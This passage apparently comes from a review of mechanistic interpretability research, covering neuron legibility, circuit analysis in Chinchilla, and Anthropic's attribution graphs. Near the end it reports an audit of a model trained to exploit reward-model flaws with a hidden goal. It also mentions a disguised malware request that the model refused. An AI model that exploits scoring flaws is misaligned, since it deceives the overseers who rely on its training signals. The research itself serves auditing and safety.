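They first set the weakest 92.2% of the MoE neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A researcher explaining one token can therefore ignore most of the neurons with only a modest loss of accuracy. The model as a whole could not necessarily do without 92.2% of its neurons, because different neurons are strongly active on different tokens. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

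Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does when it is strongly active. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped these small circuits into *modes*, each with one computational role. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that was far more important than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

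AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

| Test | Result | What would make it easy to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text | Random text is usually about something else entirely |
| Simulate strong activations token by token | Recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron | It covers only the strong activations |
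| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus | It needs only one of the neuron's roles |

The second test is the most demanding. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and restoring its activations as well as the test allows would undo 0.08 of this increase. A result of 73% means the activations predicted from the description undid about 0.058. The test measures whether a description is good enough to replace the neuron, which is close to what a circuit explanation needs. The 95% figure is less informative, since a vague description such as "American places" would often be enough to separate passages about Colorado from random text.

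To find modes and learn what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues first trace small circuits around it with attribution tools. Errors in the attribution scores can carry over into the neuron's description, so the descriptions are not an independent check on circuits found with similar scores.

### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He argues that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

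Cammarata accepts part of this. He writes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as "one thing", and that a single score should only be a rough guide. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Cammarata would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. When he looked more closely at strong activations in small samples, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

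Saying that a neuron is "not an arbitrary mixture" is a weaker claim than saying it has "one meaning". For example, the history of the "iy" neuron explains why it responds to "do it yourself", but ablating it could still affect both the spelling and the phrase. An attribution score depends on which of a neuron's roles were active on the prompt, not on whether those roles have a common origin. Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron by its effects within circuits, which is a better criterion than the similarity of the texts that activate it, and they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

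Nanda's other objection is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. The Hindustan Times gives a deliberately odd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects is part of a plan to take over the world only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form 47 billion pairs, and researchers with a perfect description of each neuron would still not know which pairs have a special joint effect.

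Others were harsher. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that under 0.01% of a leading model's internals are understood by anyone. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

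Some of the strongest praise came from OpenAI employees. OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. This commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to checks by other groups, though it does not make the findings wrong.

### Checks outside Goodfire

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. To read a neuron's output, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens uses gradients averaged over many token positions.

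One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" both times, though it looks polysemantic from its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This result supports Goodfire's view of what neurons write, but it does not show how many different inputs can make a neuron fire, or whether two of them combined to produce its activation on a given prompt, which was the problem in the toy example with features A and B.

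They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A circuit for recalling a fact could therefore be interpretable but still large.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

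The little-known group inneratom-ai (2026) checked the sparsity result more directly. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* points out that Goodfire's figure comes from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and leaves out part of it. Every layer has a shared expert that processes all tokens, and Tigges and colleagues did not ablate it. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router chose, or 7.8%. If the shared expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping the rise in loss to 2.9% required 12% of them.

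The group then measured how many neurons per token 23 open models need for the same rise in loss. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts or router, larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
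| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons that preserve the model's predictions on general text fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number of these neurons still rose from 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. This number matters more than the share for a circuit search because the possible edges grow with its square, from about 100 million pairs to about 41 billion. Since these neurons are enough for general text, a circuit for one narrow behaviour should need far fewer of them, but the search still has to find those few among all the others.

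The study did not test whether 90% of poles have one main function, though inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will. It found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens, but it did not repeat this check on the model that Goodfire used.

### What legible neurons would leave unsolved

If most neurons have one main role, choosing a unit becomes easier. Neurons are part of the model, so two teams studying the same model have the same list of units. Researchers would not have to train an autoencoder, choose a dictionary size, or account for reconstruction error. However, neurons exist only in the MLP layers, so attention heads would still need their own unit.

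Cammarata expects neurons to become easier to explain as more of them are explained, because each one narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. Larger models also have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise. He suggests that explaining a whole network might even be easier than explaining only the parts people care about. Good descriptions could help researchers choose which neurons to patch first, for example, or notice a circuit whose parts make no sense together.

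Legible neurons would not make the search for circuits tractable in general. The hardness proofs of Adolfi and colleagues concern how neurons combine, regardless of what each one means. Both components of the max(*a*, *b*) network are legible, since each outputs 1, yet ablating one at a time misses them. A network with hundreds of thousands of legible neurons still has billions of pairs to ablate.

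## Circuit analysis of large and deployed models

Researchers found most of the early circuits in models about the size of GPT-2 small. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) applied the same techniques to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

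Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers exam questions with four options labelled A to D. Choosing the right letter is a separate skill from identifying the right answer. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 32% of questions right when judged on the text of its answer, but only 26% when judged on the letter, which is about what guessing would give. The full model got 68% of the letters right. They looked only at how Chinchilla gets from the answer to the letter, not at how it identifies the answer, and used six subjects in which it does well.

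Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads. The researchers did not patch them all. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so one forward pass is enough to calculate what each component contributes directly to the logits:

direct contribution = *W*<sub>U</sub> *f* / RMS

Here *f* is the component's output, *W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix that converts the stream into logits, and RMS is the overall size of the final stream, treated as a constant. They then subtracted the average over the four letters, so a component scored only if it favoured one letter over the others.

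Across 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 components from one question into a run on another, Chinchilla mostly gave the first question's letter.

This calculation finds only the end of the circuit, because it leaves out indirect effects. Patching the 45 components one at a time gave a different ranking. The two with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this. Head 18 of layer 24 had a total effect larger than its direct contribution. It collects information from the text of the correct answer, which later heads use to find the letter.

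Some of those later heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it to the output. Others attend about equally to all four letters, or always to the same one. Most of the MLP layers also favour one or two particular letters. Chinchilla's general ability to answer these questions therefore seems to come partly from components that lack that ability themselves.

### What the correct-letter heads look for

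Lieberum and colleagues guessed that a correct-letter head attends to "the *N*th item in a list". Its query would encode the number of the correct item, and the key at each label would encode that item's number. They could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance on the exam questions. The keys for the four letters formed a tetrahedron, the shape that puts four points in three dimensions at equal distances from each other.

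If these heads simply counted items, it should not matter what the labels are. The researchers tested this by changing the prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed heads |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | Patching the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the heads paid almost no attention to the labels |

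The heads seem to respond partly to an item's position and partly to the letters A to D themselves. The researchers wrote a short program to describe a head, with variables such as "item number", but the program is only a first approximation and does not predict what the head would do with labels such as 1, 2, C, D.

The study located the components in a model of this size but only partly explained what they compute. Size may not be the cause, since the published circuit for GPT-2 small also works less well when its sentences are changed slightly. Lieberum and colleagues called their results relatively noisy and at times contradictory, and they considered the manual work a strong reason to automate.

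### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic explain why a model produced a particular token on a particular prompt. They use an attribution graph, which shows how the learned features active on the prompt affect each other and the output.

The features come from a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to compute an MLP layer's output from its input. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If *x*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations *a*<sup>ℓ</sup> and the reconstructed MLP output *ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> are

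*a*<sup>ℓ</sup> = JumpReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> *x*<sup>ℓ</sup>), *ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> = Σ<sub>k≤ℓ</sub> *W*<sub>dec</sub><sup>k→ℓ</sup> *a*<sup>k</sup>

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

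Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer model, using their best transcoder for it, and the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They left out easy cases by using only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku.

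A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining an output. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, and construct the graph from it:

1. Run the original model and record its activations, including where each attention head attends.
2. Add an *error node* at each layer and token position. It holds the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction.
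3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values from step 1.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error node on every later feature and on the output.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
6. Group features with related meanings by hand into "supernodes".
7. Test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

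After steps 2 and 3, the corrected model by construction gives exactly the same output as the original, regardless of the transcoder's quality. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effects linear. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is the activation of *s* multiplied by a fixed weight, and the edges into *t* add up to its input. Suppose two features with activations 2 and 1 connect to *t* with weights 0.5 and −0.3, and an error node adds 0.2. The input to *t* is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, and *t* is active if its threshold is below 0.9. These edges avoid the saturation errors that gradient corrections try to fix only because the graph holds the saturating parts of the model constant.

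### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, the program takes the absolute value of each edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If *A* is the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of every length, is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)<sup>−1</sup> − *I*

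For example, if a "Texas" feature provides 0.4 of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" provides 0.5 of the input to the output, this path adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the score for "Texas". A direct edge of 0.1 from "Texas" to the output would raise the score to 0.3. Because the program ignores signs, a feature whose positive and negative effects cancel still gets a high score and stays in the graph.

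Pruning makes a graph easier to read but leaves more of the computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, which falls as more of the important inputs come from error nodes or from nodes that the program has removed. These are their figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
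| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in their case studies are even simpler because they show only the supernodes the researchers found most interesting. The researchers did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

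In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to activate "say Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself, setting each to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

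The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the swap produced the specific new answer that the graph predicted. Swaps to places that were not US states also worked, but some required a stronger intervention.

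The effects of these interventions on other features are weaker evidence. The method holds the earlier layers fixed during the intervention, so some of these effects necessarily agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. This is the researchers' rough estimate, and they do not claim that the prompts were a representative sample. The published cases come from the successful quarter, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model does. In a study of rhyming poems, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems. In the other half, either Claude 3.5 Haiku had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the word.

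### Errors and missing features

Error nodes affect other nodes, but the graph does not show what produces them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. A transcoder learns from typical text and is likely to do worst on unusual prompts like this one, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

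The reconstruction error was also larger in the larger model. It was about 11.5% in the 18-layer model with 10 million features, and 21.7% in Haiku even with 30 million. Adding features reduces the error but also makes the features narrower, which is a known defect of learned dictionaries. When the researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them.

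A transcoder can also reproduce the right activations by the wrong steps. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original 18-layer model and in the corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged quickly over further layers, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

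Cross-layer features make this harder to judge because they shorten the chains. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph from single-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read. But the single-layer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If the model does work that way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

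Graphs also show only active features, but an inactive feature can matter if something has suppressed it. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku confidently answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works when the researcher already suspects what is missing, but there are tens of millions of inactive features, too many to look through.

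### Tracing attention

An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. It omits the mechanism, which is that a head attended to "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". Studies of small models had already explained this behaviour, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a step backwards in this respect.

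The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that the model had copied the "B". The Chinchilla study had explained much more of this step because it examined attention heads directly, the part of the model that graphs handle worst. It was weakest on MLP layers, which it treated as single units and which graphs handle best.

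In principle, a graph can include the missing step. Queries and keys are both built from features, so if we ignore the parts that the features do not capture, a head's attention score is

Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub> *b*<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub>

where *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>j</sub> are feature activations at the two positions and *w*<sub>ij</sub> is a weight for the pair. With 235 active features at each position, there are about 55,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions. The reason for attending may also be spread over several heads, so studying one head at a time could be misleading.

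*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) adds attention scores, broken down by pairs of features, to attribution graphs. In May 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying the behaviour of attention heads. Both make attention easier to examine, but a person still has to interpret the results.

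### One graph for every token

Each graph explains one output token on one prompt, so a 10,000-token answer would need 10,000 graphs. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture after one or two hours, not counting validation. At that rate, interpreting the whole answer would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or five to ten years of full-time work. Most tokens in a long answer are not worth this effort, but researchers would still have to choose which ones to analyze.

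One way to avoid starting again on each prompt is to study the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every input. Ignoring attention, the connection from feature *i* to a later feature *j* is a *virtual weight* *V*<sub>ij</sub>, which measures how far the directions that *i* writes line up with the direction that *j* reads. Many large virtual weights are only interference between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

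*V*<sub>ij</sub> × E[*a*<sub>i</sub>*a*<sub>j</sub>] / E[*a*<sub>j</sub>]

where E is the average over a large body of text. Many more of the strongest connections then made sense. But if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, and the formula gives their connection a weight near zero. It therefore tends to hide the same suppression that graphs of single prompts miss.

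The approach worked best on addition. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could see exactly when each feature was active. Features for "say a number ending in 5" received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, and this held across many sums. Outside arithmetic, the researchers found most of the general connections hard to understand.

Even with addition, they made many mistakes when labelling features from examples of ordinary text. For example, they labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually detected a 6 and a 9 being added. They point out that labels for vaguer concepts, such as different degrees of refusal, are probably worse.

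### Open tools and automatic labels

In May 2025, Anthropic released its tracing software (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), which let other groups make graphs for open models. The library, *circuit-tracer*, requires a transcoder already trained for the model being studied. The early examples used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which are far smaller than leading commercial models. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models.

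Researchers can also skip the transcoder and build graphs from neurons, as Goodfire did for a 35-billion-parameter model. Ameisen and colleagues had tried this in 2025 by setting all weakly active neurons to zero, and found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on all their measures. Their comparison used a simple cut-off and different models from Goodfire's, so it does not establish which unit is better for larger models.

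Grouping features has been hard to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering them by their output directions and by their connections, but neither produced all the groups they needed. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) instead runs a graph's features on a series of related prompts and groups those that respond in similar ways. The method also helps show which features keep their role when, for example, one city replaces another, and so which parts of a graph might be reusable. Birardi tested it on only five prompts, mostly simple facts like the Dallas example.

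Anthropic has continued to publish short studies of particular behaviours. Kauvar (2025) looked at how a persona changes the assistant's response, and Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied "harm pressure" in multiple-choice questions. Anthropic asks readers to treat these studies as preliminary results, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### Why laboratories changed their priorities

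In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses problems it thinks matter directly for making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are tests that stand in for those problems and can be run on today's models.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the reasoning in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). One of his examples was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, where simple steering (adding a direction to the model's activations) worked better than more complex methods. Nanda concluded that researchers should test their methods against a concrete goal, since a method can produce convincing explanations without being the best way to solve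 any problem.

The team had already scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

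Anthropic's recent work has also moved beyond circuit tracing. Its Transformer Circuits Thread lists a December 2025 post on *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. Anthropic has since trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and has studied how models represent emotions. These projects mostly examine what a model represents, without trying to trace every step from prompt to answer. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had called attribution graphs a stepping stone and written that they would quite likely switch to significantly different methods.

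None of this proves that circuit analysis cannot scale. DeepMind's argument is about the best use of researchers' time, and a method can be possible but too slow to be worth pursuing. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected use, arguing that nobody could have predicted what the work of Newton or Darwin would lead to. That is a fair defence of basic research, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough from circuits in particular. Opinion has since become more optimistic about scaling. In October 2026, Cammarata, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, claimed that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

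### Can a large model have a short explanation?

An AI Frontiers article makes a more fundamental objection. It argues that large models are complex systems whose behaviour arises from many weak interactions, so researchers should study them at a higher level, through patterns of activity across many neurons, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without following individual molecules.

The article also argues that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out some of an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte. If a kilobyte were enough to describe the model's behaviour, nobody would need the terabytes. A short explanation will tend to leave out rare cases, where many of the risks are.

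This is a strong argument against a short and complete explanation of a whole model. It is less convincing against circuits, which are meant to explain one behaviour at a time. A complete explanation also doesn't have to be short. Programmers don't remember all the code of an operating system, but they can look up the part they need. This works because programmers divided the software into fairly independent parts. It would work less well for a network whose components compensate for each other and serve many tasks at once.

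The article cites the Chinchilla study as evidence, but is only partly right that performance fell when the task format changed slightly. Changing the separators or removing the introduction made no significant difference, and Chinchilla itself did badly with numbered options. The result with random letters does support the article's point, because the short description of the heads failed on a case it should have covered.

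Partial explanations can still be useful. Nanda regards interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards that developers should combine, so it does not have to catch every problem. In one of the Haiku studies, Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of the model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the scoring system used during training, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed a weak path from features for these flaws and several stronger paths from ordinary cooking features. Suppressing the features for the flaws changed the answer to "vegetables", even though the graph explained only part of the computation.

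The researchers knew about the hidden goal in advance, which made the features easier to recognise. Lindsey and colleagues think such audits could sometimes catch a real problem. They also warn that finding nothing is only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because there is a significant chance that the method missed the computation that mattered.
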